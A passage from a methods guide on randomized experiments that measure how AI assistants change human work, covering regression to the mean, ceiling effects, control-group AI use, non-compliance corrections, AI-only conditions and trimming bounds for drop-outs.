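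The reason the gap between more and less educated participants narrowed is less certain. Among participants who used the assistant, 64% submitted an answer containing a complete copy of its text, and people who submit the same model's answer will get similar scores whatever their education. Everyone later answered questions about the problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated participants who hadn't, so they had taken in some of what they submitted. They still scored 0.20 standard deviations below more educated participants who had used it.

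Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, found no such narrowing between education groups. They gave 1,041 British adults three short tasks: improving a rude email, judging two texts about a universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage. Encouraging people to use ChatGPT raised scores by 0.8, 0.4 and 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Gains were about the same for people with and without degrees, and for people in professional and other jobs. Younger people gained more. Those under 36 did little or no better than those over 50 without ChatGPT, but scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher with it.

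Haslberger and colleagues also report that ChatGPT reduced the variation in grades on two of the three tasks. But they measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the average, and ChatGPT raised the average. On the email task, the ratio fell from 38% to 36%. If the average rose from 3 to 3.8 points, for example, the standard deviation rose from 1.15 to 1.38. Whatever the starting average, the published figures imply that the spread in points grew on all three tasks. One reason may be that only some people in the ChatGPT group used it. The study had no baseline task, so the researchers could not check whether the people who gained most had been weak to begin with.

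Wiles and colleagues studied consultants doing work outside their training. The consultants, most of whom could barely code, had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks and used either GPT-4 or ordinary web resources. The table shows how many percentage points the 487 consultants who finished were from a benchmark set by data scientists working without AI.

| Task | All, without AI | All, with AI | Gain | Competent coders, without AI | Competent coders, with AI | Gain |
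|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 | −56 | −5 | 51 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 | −21 | −5 | 16 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 | −47 | −20 | 27 |

According to the paper, the least experienced coders gained most on the coding and statistics tasks. These averages support that for statistics but not for coding, where competent coders gained slightly more than the whole group. Competent coders also gained much more than the whole group on prediction. In a later test without AI, the people who had used GPT-4 answered technical questions no better than the others.

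In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students at Texas A&M University studied language models for three days, using either ChatGPT alone or anything except a language model, and then sat an exam. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the others 48%. Students' skill with AI predicted who gained from ChatGPT, but their grades and their scores on a test before the study did not clearly predict this. The result for grades is weak evidence that they don't matter, because a study this size could easily miss a moderate difference between subgroups. The paper is also unclear about how it measured skill with AI. It lists the skill among the things students rated for themselves, then says that the measure came from their behaviour and not from self-ratings. If it was a self-rating, confident students may have gained more, whether or not they were skilled. The exam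 also measured what students had learned, not how well they work with AI.

### Why the studies disagree

Other studies also differ on which participants gain more from AI. According to the education paper's review, customer-support staff with little experience gained about 30% from an AI assistant, while the most experienced gained little. In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI advice helped those whose businesses were already doing well and hurt the others. In a university debating competition, the better debaters gained more.

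The results differ partly because the studies recruited different people. Haslberger and colleagues recruited only people who already had a ChatGPT account, about 16% of those the polling company asked in spring 2023. People without a degree who had signed up that early were probably unusually keen on technology. The Argentine experiment did not require an account.

The tasks differed as well. The Argentine researchers designed theirs to be hard for less educated people, so there was a gap in performance that AI could narrow. In the British study, graduates scored clearly higher than non-graduates only on the hardest task. It also matters how much of the task the AI can do alone. If it can write a good reply to the boss, anyone can submit one. But an entrepreneur who gets advice from it has to tell good advice from bad and then act on it, which probably takes skill that weaker entrepreneurs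 lack.

The tool matters too. An assistant that sits beside the task with the report already loaded is easy to use. With ChatGPT in 2023, people had to open another window and work out what to paste into it. Even with the same tool, groups may differ in how much they use it, as they did at Alibaba. Access to AI then narrows the gap between weaker and stronger staff partly because the weaker staff use it more often.

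Riedl and Weidmann think that AI can narrow the gap due to differences in solo ability and widen the gap due to differences in skill with AI. In their data, an advantage in solo ability made less than half as much difference once people had AI, while skill with AI made more difference on questions that the model usually got right. They report that AI compressed the spread of ability by 59%, but this is the reduction in variance. The standard deviation fell by about 35%.

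These results provide little evidence about inequality in the labour market. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments give everyone the same task, while juniors and seniors, or people in different occupations, mostly do different tasks in their jobs.

### Why weak performers seem to gain most

In a crossover, subtracting each person's no-AI score from their score with AI will make people with low no-AI scores appear to gain more, even if AI helps everyone equally.

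Suppose AI adds exactly one point to everyone's score, and the test has a reliability of 0.5, meaning half the variance in scores comes from luck. The average score without AI is 5. Someone who scored 3 without AI was probably unlucky as well as weak, and our best guess of that person's ability is 4, halfway back to the average. With AI, that person should score 5, an apparent gain of two points.

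| Score without AI | Likely ability | Expected score with AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

The apparent gain falls by 0.5 for each extra point of no-AI score, although the true gain is one point in every row. In general,

apparent gain = true gain − (1 − reliability) × (no-AI score − average no-AI score)

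*When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) describes two problems behind this pattern. Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Mathematical coupling occurs because the no-AI score is compared with a gain calculated from that same score, so bad luck on the no-AI task lowers the score and raises the gain.

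The researcher can avoid this by giving people a separate baseline task, done without AI, and using it only to sort them by skill. Someone who scores 3 on the baseline again has a likely ability of 4, but should now score 4 in the unassisted session and 5 in the assisted one, which gives the correct gain of one point. With separate groups, the researcher compares assisted and unassisted people who had the same baseline score, as Noy and Zhang could do with their opening task.

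A noisy baseline still makes any real difference look smaller. If AI's benefit truly falls by 0.4 points for each extra point of ability, the measured drop will be only 0.2 with a baseline reliability of 0.5, while the faulty method would give 0.7. Averaging two baseline tasks raises the reliability to 0.67 and the measured drop to 0.27. Dividing by the reliability would recover the full 0.4, but only if the researcher knows the reliability well, and an estimate from a few dozen participants is usually rough.

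Percentage gains need the same care. The education paper's review reports gains of about 43% for the weaker half of Dell'Acqua and colleagues' consultants and 17% for the stronger half. If those figures compare each person's score with their own baseline, regression to the mean explains some of the difference. Percentages also make gains from a low start look large. For example, a gain of 1.3 points from a score of 3 is 43%, while a gain of 1 point from a score of 6 is 17%.

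### When the best work runs out of marks

Because rubrics have a top score, AI can seem to help weaker participants more than stronger ones even when it helps both equally. Suppose AI improves everyone's work by three points on a scale that stops at 10. Weak writers go from 4 to 7. Strong writers would go from 8 to 11, but the scale limits them to 10. The gap shrinks from four points to three, although both groups improved equally. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes the same problem in exams, where scores pile up near 100, the exam stops distinguishing among the best students and the variance shrinks.

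The researcher can check for this by reporting how many people in each group scored at or near the maximum. In the Argentine experiment, 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated AI users scored between 9.75 and 10. That eight-point difference could have narrowed the gap slightly, but it can't explain a narrowing of 0.41 standard deviations. The extra 8% of top answers would have had to deserve about five standard deviations more than the rubric could give (0.41 ÷ 0.08). The pairwise grading is also reassuring, because comparing two answers involves no maximum score.

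Riedl and Weidmann used multiple-choice questions, and acknowledge that some of the equalising they found reflects the best participants having little room to improve. Ma and colleagues analysed ranks because their scores, which ran from zero to full marks, bunched at both ends. The best way to prevent a ceiling effect is to pilot the rubric on strong participants' AI-assisted work, since a scale that leaves plenty of room for unassisted work may leave none once people have AI.

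### Training before the experiment

Many experiments begin with a short lesson on using the AI. This makes the treatment more uniform, because participants don't spend part of the task learning the interface. The Argentine participants did a brief practice exercise that taught them to give the assistant instructions and context. The exercise was unrelated to the business problem, so that it wouldn't teach them how to solve it. Only 77% finished the exercise, so the treatment still varied somewhat.

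Wiles and colleagues trained both groups for 15 to 20 minutes. The AI group practised prompting ChatGPT on technical problems, while the others practised using Google and the programming site Stack Overflow. Because both groups practised, the AI group's lead can't have come from being the only one to warm up.

Training participants makes the experiment less like ordinary use, since many workers get a licence but no training. If the employer who will use the result plans to train staff, the experiment should include similar training. If the employer doesn't, an experiment with training measures the combined effect of the tool and the training. Twenty minutes of training also won't give a beginner the skill of someone with hundreds of hours of practice, so experimenters still need to ask participants about past use.

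Training can also change who benefits from AI. Anand and Idan gave some of the weaker students in the ChatGPT group a map showing which topics to study and in what order. These students averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for similar students without the map, though this difference could be due to chance. Their scores also varied less (a standard deviation of 14 points rather than 22). An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

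Training doesn't always help. On Dell'Acqua and colleagues' brand case, consultants with GPT-4 and training were right less often than those with GPT-4 alone. The researchers could see this only because they had randomly assigned the training as a third condition. Where the budget allows, adding such a condition is the best way to separate the effect of the training from that of the tool.

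## What each condition may use, and whether people comply

Researchers give the assisted group tools as well as training, and "with AI" can mean a chat window in a browser or an agent that opens people's files and runs code. "Without AI" is just as unclear now that search engines use AI to write answers. The comparison also depends on people keeping to their condition, and some don't.

### Describing the assisted condition

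For the depot memo, a usable description might read: "Participants could use one named model, in the version of a given date, through a chat window with web search and file upload. They did not have to use it. Beforehand, they read a one-page guide with two sample prompts." Each of these details can change the result. The date matters because a model's name often covers several versions. Without file upload, people have to copy the figures from the two-page pack into the chat. With an agent that could edit the memo directly, the person would mostly check its work.

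Allowing AI and requiring it are different treatments. Contractor and Reyes told their students to feel free to use ChatGPT if they typically did, and gave each a logged-in account, but only 69% used it. The Argentine experiment on education put the assistant next to the task, and the figures in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* imply that 81% of less educated and 86% of more educated participants used it. Requiring AI raises the share of people who use it, but it also makes them use it for steps they would do faster by hand, which few employers want. A researcher who requires AI has to say what counts as use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks.

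For *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five of the paper's authors reproduced results from 20 research papers, with and without an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They used the same prompt template throughout. A shared template reduces differences in prompting skill, but the result then applies to the model with that template. People who write their own prompts may do better or worse.

### When the model changes during the study

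In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, all but one randomised. The studies had a median of 110 participants, ranging from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000. Most interviewees worked at American universities or research institutes and only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

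The researchers rated nine problems by how specific they are to language models. Only the problem of the model changing without notice during the study got the top rating. One interviewee's team saw a model start refusing requests it had previously carried out, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

If a model update reaches everyone in the assisted condition at once, the comparison stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of two models. An update is a bigger problem if the conditions run at different times, or if some participants get the new version before others. Researchers can ask the provider for a fixed version, record the version used in every session, and run both conditions every week. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) took the last approach in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They held seven one-day events between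 February and November 2024, while OpenAI offered six versions of ChatGPT, and randomised teams to conditions separately at each event.

### What "without AI" means now

Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners define the unassisted condition in very different ways. Some allow only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic completion before they had Copilot, so an AI effect is always relative to some earlier tool. These are the main choices today:

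| The unassisted group may use | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| No AI at all, with AI answers in search and AI code completion switched off | The value of all AI together |
| Search with AI answers and code completion, but no chatbots or agents | The value of an assistant on top of the AI in ordinary tools |
| Whatever they normally use, including AI | The value of this tool over present practice |
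| An older model | The value of the newer model |

METR's early-2025 trial banned all generative AI on unassisted tasks. A full ban gives the clearest contrast, but fewer and fewer people work that way. Allowing the AI built into search engines is probably the most useful baseline for an employer deciding whether to buy licences, since employees will have that AI either way.

A ban on "AI tools" leaves participants to guess which tools the researcher means. Contractor and Reyes banned "generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude, or other AI assistants", but the computers in that condition had a Google tab open. Google had been putting AI-written answers above some of its results since 2024, so a student could have read one without opening an assistant. The study's main measure of AI use counted only ChatGPT and would have missed this. The instructions to participants should name search answers,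 code completion, grammar checkers and translation tools, and say which are allowed.

People also lose the habit of working without AI. More than 80% of students at the college where Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment already used it. An analyst who has written every memo with an assistant for two years may take longer without one than they did before. The experiment then measures how much the analyst loses when AI is taken away, which may be more than they gained from getting it. Researchers should ask how participants normally work and report the answer for both groups, so that readers can tell whether the result reflects losing AI or gaining it.

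### Keeping everything else the same

The guidelines recommend that both groups get the same interface apart from the AI. Suppose the AI panel also keeps the source pack visible beside the draft, while the unassisted group has to switch pages to check sources. If switching adds four minutes per memo, and memos take 40 minutes without AI and 28 with it, a third of the 12-minute saving comes from the layout. The unassisted group should get the same panel, with the source pack but without the assistant.

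Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect the results. Those who expect AI to help may work with more energy, and those without it may feel unfairly treated. Contractor and Reyes recruited students for "a study on learning" without mentioning AI, but those who could use it still enjoyed the task more, by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. Pride can also make people without AI try harder. Brodeur and colleagues think this may have happened among researchers with strong coding skills in the teams without AI.

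Telling people only about their own condition reduces the effects of their expectations, but this works only with separate groups, because everyone in a crossover learns about both conditions. Paskov and colleagues add that a researcher may not want to remove expectations at all. Outside the experiment, someone who buys an AI licence also expects it to help, and if that expectation makes the person work faster, the employer still benefits.

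### How often people use AI anyway

It is hard to keep a control group from using AI, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compared this with a drug trial, where patients who don't get the drug usually can't obtain it elsewhere.

Estimates of AI use among online workers vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in total and found that the share giving AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the Argentine experiment, the researchers classified 13% of the unassisted group as probable AI users. They had direct evidence for 6%, and another 7% had left the page and then added a large block of text at once.

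Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Prolific workers in November 2024 to write 20 picture captions each, with a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told half the workers that ChatGPT would do the ranking and the other half that a person would. Workers who expected ChatGPT pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for those who expected a person. Experimenters who use human graders should therefore say so in the instructions. Pasting is only a rough sign of AI use, because people also paste their own drafts.

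*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), published in October, is the largest source. It combines a survey of 2,500 Prolific workers with the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users, which the researchers matched to 712,930 pieces of work submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came largely from a few workers. That is reassuring, but the histories show only ChatGPT use, and the average covers more than 127,000 studies, including many where AI would hardly save any effort. Participants would be much more tempted to use AI when writing a 400-word memo with a bonus for quality.

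### Preventing and detecting it

| Measure | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Proctors in the room | An assistant open on the screen | Brief use, and anything done remotely |
| Logs of the AI account provided | Every prompt sent from that account | Personal accounts |
| Screen recording | Everything on that screen | A phone or second computer |
| Blocked sites or restricted laptops | Known AI services | Phones, and services not on the list |
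| Records of pasting and keystrokes | Text that arrives in blocks | Retyped text, and AI used only for ideas |
| Software that detects AI text | Writing in a typical AI style | Edited text (and it raises false alarms) |
| Disclosure without penalty | Use that nobody could see | People who still won't admit it |

Contractor and Reyes supervised participants most strictly. They ran the two conditions in separate computer labs at the same time, chose at random which lab got AI, and put two proctors with seating charts in each. Separate rooms prevent what Paskov and colleagues call spillover, where participants with AI pass on its answers or methods to those without. About 1% of the students assigned to work without AI used it while writing their essays.

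The proctors did less well later in the same session, when everyone took a short knowledge test with all outside help banned. About 5% of students from the condition without AI broke the rule, compared with roughly 18% of those who had been allowed AI for the essay. These figures include violations that students later admitted, and the proctors had caught only about half of the offenders in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes suggest that using AI may weaken people's respect for rules against it. A simpler explanation is that the AI group's computers had started the session with ChatGPT open and logged in. Either way, this is a form of carryover, so in a crossover the researcher should log people out of the assistant before the unassisted session.

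Detection software would not have reliably identified who cheated. It flagged 12.8% of the text written by students assigned to work without AI, though almost none of them had used it. A researcher who excluded flagged essays would mostly have excluded honest work.

Asking people whether they used AI works better than one might expect, if they lose nothing by answering honestly. When Almog and colleagues asked directly, 13 of the 208 workers said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. When the researchers offered $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 said it would, including 13 who had never pasted anything. This question measures something slightly different, since people may worry that their own writing looks artificial. Also, only half of the 26 workers who had pasted text in nearly every round predicted a flag. For an experiment on productivity,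 it is probably better to ask plainly at the end, after payment is secure, "Did you use AI on any task where we asked you not to? Your answer won't affect your pay."

Trying to prevent AI use can backfire. Xu and Malkin found that asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste both reduced its use, but didn't necessarily improve the answers. Some people who would have pasted an AI's answer may have typed a careless one themselves. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes instead. Almog and colleagues left pasting unrestricted because they feared a block would prompt people to look for ways around it.

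A bonus for quality encourages people to try as they would at work, but it also gives the unassisted group a reason to cheat by using AI. Brodeur and colleagues offered every participant co-authorship of the paper regardless of their team's results, which removed most of the motive to cheat. For a study that pays people to write a memo online, a modest bonus and a supervised video call are a reasonable compromise. In METR's early-2025 trial, where programmers recorded their screens and earned the same either way, 54 recordings showed three cases of cheating.

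### Correcting for non-compliance

Suppose 90% of the people allowed to use AI do so, as do 10% of the people told not to. The group allowed to use AI scores 4 points higher on average. This difference is the effect of assignment, and it understates the effect of AI on those who use it because the two groups differ in AI use by only 80 percentage points.

To correct for this, divide the sample into three kinds of people.

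| Kind of person | Share | Uses AI when allowed | Uses AI when forbidden | Difference between the groups, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses it | 10% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Follows the assignment | 80% | Yes | No | 5 |
| Never uses it | 10% | No | No | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 90% | 10% | 4 |

People of the first and third kinds behave the same in both groups, so they add nothing to the difference. All 4 points must come from the 80% who follow their assignment, which means AI raises their scores by 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points. Statisticians call these people compliers, and *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) calls the result the local average treatment effect. Dillon and colleagues used the same division for regular users of their office assistant.

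The calculation depends on several assumptions besides random assignment:

- Assignment affects the score only by changing whether people use AI, as *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) assumes in correcting a trial of a medicine-supply system. If the assisted group also got a writing lesson worth 1 point to everyone, only 3 of the 4 points would come from AI, and the right answer would be 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75.
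- Nobody does the opposite of what they are told, using AI only when it is forbidden. *Generative AI in Action* treats this as obviously true for Alibaba's staff, since getting access to the assistant couldn't make anyone less likely to use it.
- One person's AI use doesn't change another person's score.
- The researcher knows who used AI. If 25% of the unassisted group had cheated instead of the 10% who were caught, the effect would be 4 ÷ 0.65, or 6.2 points.

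The 5 points also apply only to the compliers. People who use AI even when forbidden may gain more or less from it than compliers do, and the experiment can't show which because they use AI in both conditions.

In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, being allowed AI raised students' test scores by 0.249 standard deviations and ChatGPT use by 67.9 percentage points. Dividing the first effect by the second gives 0.367 (the paper reports 0.366). The standard error grows in the same proportion, from 0.126 to 0.186, so the larger estimate is no stronger as evidence. The first assumption is also doubtful here. The students allowed AI cheated more on the test, and the researchers estimate that this accounts for 0.10 of the 0.249, though with much uncertainty. If some of them cheated only because ChatGPT was open in a tab, being allowed AI raised their scores in a way that didn't depend on using it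 for the essay.

When the outcome is time, the division has to be done in logarithms. A 30% saving is −0.357 in log time, and dividing that by 0.8 gives −0.446, or a saving of 36%.

Removing participants who cheat instead usually makes the estimate worse, though some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend it. Suppose 90% of people would score 70 without AI, the other 10% are weak writers who would score 50, and AI adds 10 points for anyone who uses it. Everyone in the assisted group uses it, and in the unassisted group only the weak writers cheat.

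| Analysis | Assisted average | Unassisted average | AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned | 78 | 69 | 9 |
| Cheats removed | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Everyone as assigned, divided by 0.9 | | | 10 |

Excluding participants who cheated removes weak writers from only one group, so the guidelines recommend making the effect of assignment the main result and reporting the corrected figure beside it. Preventing cheating is still better than correcting for it, because when the gap in AI use between the groups is 80 percentage points instead of 100, an experiment needs about 56% more participants to detect the same benefit (1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.56).

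### A third condition in which AI works alone

An AI-only condition shows whether people do better or worse than the AI they use. It also helps explain why assisted people might do no better than unassisted ones. The AI may be poor at the task, or it may be good at it while people ignore its work or make it worse. The AI's score when it works alone distinguishes between these explanations.

Brodeur and colleagues came close to this design. At their events, 288 researchers worked in 103 teams, and each team had seven hours to check a published social science study. Teams tried to reproduce selected results by running the original code on the original data, then looked for coding errors and proposed two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result holds up). Human-only teams could not use any AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything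 through ChatGPT. They could not read the article, code or data themselves, and could run only code that ChatGPT had written, though they could make small changes to it, such as correcting file paths.

| | Human-only, 33 teams | AI-assisted, 35 teams | AI-led, 35 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
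| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI assistance made no clear difference to reproduction, but the human-only teams succeeded so often that AI could hardly have improved on their results. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published counts runs from about 15 percentage points worse with AI to 10 points better. The evidence for a difference in major errors is much stronger (p = 0.006). The AI-led teams found hardly any, so ChatGPT was evidently poor at finding them, and the assisted teams may have trusted it too much. The assisted teams may also have spent their time on minor errors, though their lead there could be due to chance.

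In the AI-led teams, the AI was not quite working alone. People chose the prompts, and the researchers trusted them not to look at the files. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound on what AI could do, and it is certainly out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) had appeared by June 2026.

Agents that handle files themselves have made a true AI-only condition easy to run. The agent should use the same model version as the participants' tool, run during the same weeks, and get a fixed reply to any question it asks. Nobody should edit its output. Running it twenty or thirty times shows how much the quality varies. Graders should mark every run, because picking the best one would overstate the AI's performance. If single runs average 70 points with a standard deviation of 8, the best of ten will average about 82.

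## Missing participants, tasks and results

Random assignment makes the two conditions comparable only for the people and tasks that enter the experiment. It can't correct for those that never enter, and it no longer ensures a fair comparison if people drop out or hand in nothing.

| What goes missing | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| People or tasks, before assignment | A programmer won't join because half the work has to be done without AI | The comparison is still fair, but it describes only the people and tasks that remain |
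| People, after assignment | A writer learns that AI is forbidden and closes the page | The two groups may no longer be alike |
| Results of single tasks | A programmer abandons an unassisted task after 90 minutes | The longest times disappear, mostly from one condition |

### Programmers who would not work without AI

The trial that METR began in August 2025 to update its result from earlier that year had missing participants, tasks and results. Ten of the 16 original programmers returned, and METR recruited 47 others from a wider range of open-source projects, some of them smaller and newer. As before, the programmers described each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI allowed. The data cover more than 800 tasks. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

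| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) calls these figures an unreliable signal, though they look better for AI than the 19% slowdown of early 2025. More programmers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, but nobody knows what share of tasks they held back. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

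METR concludes that the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, because the missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most. It thinks the losses affect only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias. It also believes that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. METR attributes the losses mainly to programmers expecting more from AI, but the pay cut also gave people less reason to put up with working without it.

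The post lists six other approaches: shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay; records of how people use AI in their normal work; questionnaires; fixed tasks; tests of AI agents working alone; and assigning each programmer to one condition for the whole study. METR has since tried a questionnaire and a fixed task.

Surveys also have missing participants. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, while the rate among its own staff and their contacts was much higher. The 349 respondents may therefore be unusually interested in AI or unusually close to METR.

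### How far withheld tasks can move the result

Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is

(60 × 10% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 26%

If a programmer submits all 60 tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time but withholds 20 of the 40 on which it saves 50%, the experiment measures an average saving of (60 × 10% + 20 × 50%) ÷ 80 = 20%. That is correct for the 80 submitted tasks but too low for the programmer's work as a whole, where the average is 26%.

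Leaving out a single task can greatly change the measured time saving. One of METR's programmers admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If a list had one such task and 20 one-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, AI would cut the total from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%. Without the long task, the saving would be 10%.

METR published its data, and an outside analyst reanalysed it using the forecasts that programmers had made before assignment. AI reduced the time taken by about 6% across all the tasks, by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. If programmers can tell in advance where AI will help, those who withhold such tasks will lower the estimate. However, the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and calculated no confidence intervals,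 so this is weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. The analyst also put the saving at about 20% if half of the tasks and programmers were missing and AI helped those as much as it helped the best cases in the data. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about the missing work, which nobody timed.

Researchers could ask programmers to list the tasks they are holding back and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Comparing these forecasts with those for the submitted tasks would show how different the missing tasks are, and would take only a few minutes of each programmer's time.

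### People who leave after assignment

People who drop out after learning their condition are a more serious threat, because the condition may be the reason they left. Researchers should start by reporting how many people finished in each condition. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* does so for every combination of education and condition, and finds no statistically significant difference in completion (p = 0.53). Similar completion rates are reassuring, but they don't prove that the same kinds of people left each group. For example, slow writers might leave one group out of frustration while fast writers leave the other out of boredom.

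If the drop-out rates differ, researchers can calculate how much the drop-outs could have biased the result. The economist David Lee developed the usual method, called trimming bounds, for a study of the Job Corps, a US training programme for poor young people. The study chose at random who could enrol, but researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and the training affected who had a job. Lee points out in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008) that the employed people in the two groups may therefore differ, even though the groups were alike at the start.

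Suppose 20 people write a memo with AI and 20 without, and 18 finish with AI but only 15 without. If having AI never stops anyone from finishing, then about 15 of the assisted finishers would have finished anyway, and about three finished only because they had AI. The unassisted finishers include no such people, so a fair comparison of finishers should leave those three out.

Suppose 90% of participants with AI finish a memo, but only 75% of those without it do. One sixth of the assisted memos (1 − 75/90), or three of 18, may then come from people who would not have finished without AI. The researcher can't tell which three these are, but can find out how much they matter by comparing the groups twice, once without the three best assisted memos and once without the three worst. If three assisted memos score 40, three score 50, and so on up to 90, the assisted average is 60 in the first comparison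 and 70 in the second. The unassisted memos average 62, so the estimated effect of AI lies between −2 and 8 points.

| Assisted memos included | Average with AI | Average without AI | AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 65 | 62 | +3 |
| All but the best three | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| All but the worst three | 70 | 62 | +8 |

The effect on people who would finish either way lies between −2 and +8, so drop-outs alone could explain the apparent benefit. Both limits are also subject to chance variation. If the outcome is time instead of a score, the researcher removes the fastest sixth to calculate one limit and the slowest sixth to calculate the other.

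A researcher who assumes nothing about the drop-outs has to allow for every missing memo scoring 0 or 100, which gives a range of −13 to +22 for everyone in the example. The assumption made an even bigger difference in Lee's study. Trimming put the effect on wages four years after people applied to the programme between −3.7% and +11.2%, whereas the assumption-free range was −75% to +80%.

This assumption can fail if some people leave because they can't use AI and others leave because they dislike using it. *Better Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) shows that the corresponding assumption fails for the Job Corps. Semenova's version of the method requires only that the effect on drop-out runs in one direction among people with the same characteristics at the start, and it uses those characteristics to narrow the range. In an AI experiment, a baseline task could measure characteristics such as writing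 skill. If all the strong writers finish in both conditions, only the weak writers' memos need trimming. Lee's original method also assumes that each person's assignment is independent of everyone else's, so researchers who grouped people by skill before assigning them need an adapted calculation, which *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) develops.

### Trimming in practice

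*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap which shows that the bounds can be useful but are sometimes uninformative. Everyone had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so the experiment compares two ways of using it. Pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a plan for adopting AI in their department. Half the pairs worked as they liked. The others had to talk the plan through on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

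Each group had 97 pairs. Of the pairs who worked as they liked, 93 produced a plan, but only 71 of those who followed the set procedure did. The plans from the set procedure scored 5.0 points lower on average on a 22-point scale. Removing the highest-scoring 23.7% of the other group's plans narrows the gap to 3.3 points, and removing the lowest-scoring 23.7% instead widens it to 7.0, so drop-out can't explain the whole gap. Trimming doesn't correct for time of day, though, and all the pairs who worked as they liked did so in the morning, while all the others worked in the afternoon.

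Later that day, everyone wrote a document alone after one of two kinds of training, and 37% of one group and 55% of the other handed in nothing. The group with more missing documents scored slightly higher. But with so many missing, the bounds on the difference between the groups run from −1.6 to +1.9 on a 20-point scale, so the experiment can't show which training was better.

Farach and colleagues also treated failure to produce a document as a result in its own right. This is sensible because a manager would want to know that 26 of 97 pairs produced no plan with the set procedure, compared with four of 97 without it.

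Researchers sometimes trim the larger group until both groups have the same number of people. In a reading comprehension experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people remained in the AI group and 83 in the other after exclusions. The researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group. This favored the AI group, but its members still solved fewer questions than the others (78% against 89%), so the finding that AI did harm held up. But equal numbers are the right target only if the groups started out the same size. In Peng and colleagues' web server experiment, 35 people finished in each group, but 45 had started with Copilot and 50 without. Trimming to equalize the completion rates, which were 78% and 70%, would remove a tenth of the Copilot results.

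### Tasks that nobody finishes

When someone abandons a task, the researcher still knows something about how long it would have taken. Here are two invented sets of five tasks, in minutes:

| | Times | Average of finished tasks | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30, 40, 50, 70, abandoned after 90 | 47.5 | 50 |
| With AI | 20, 30, 35, 50, 60 | 39 | 35 |

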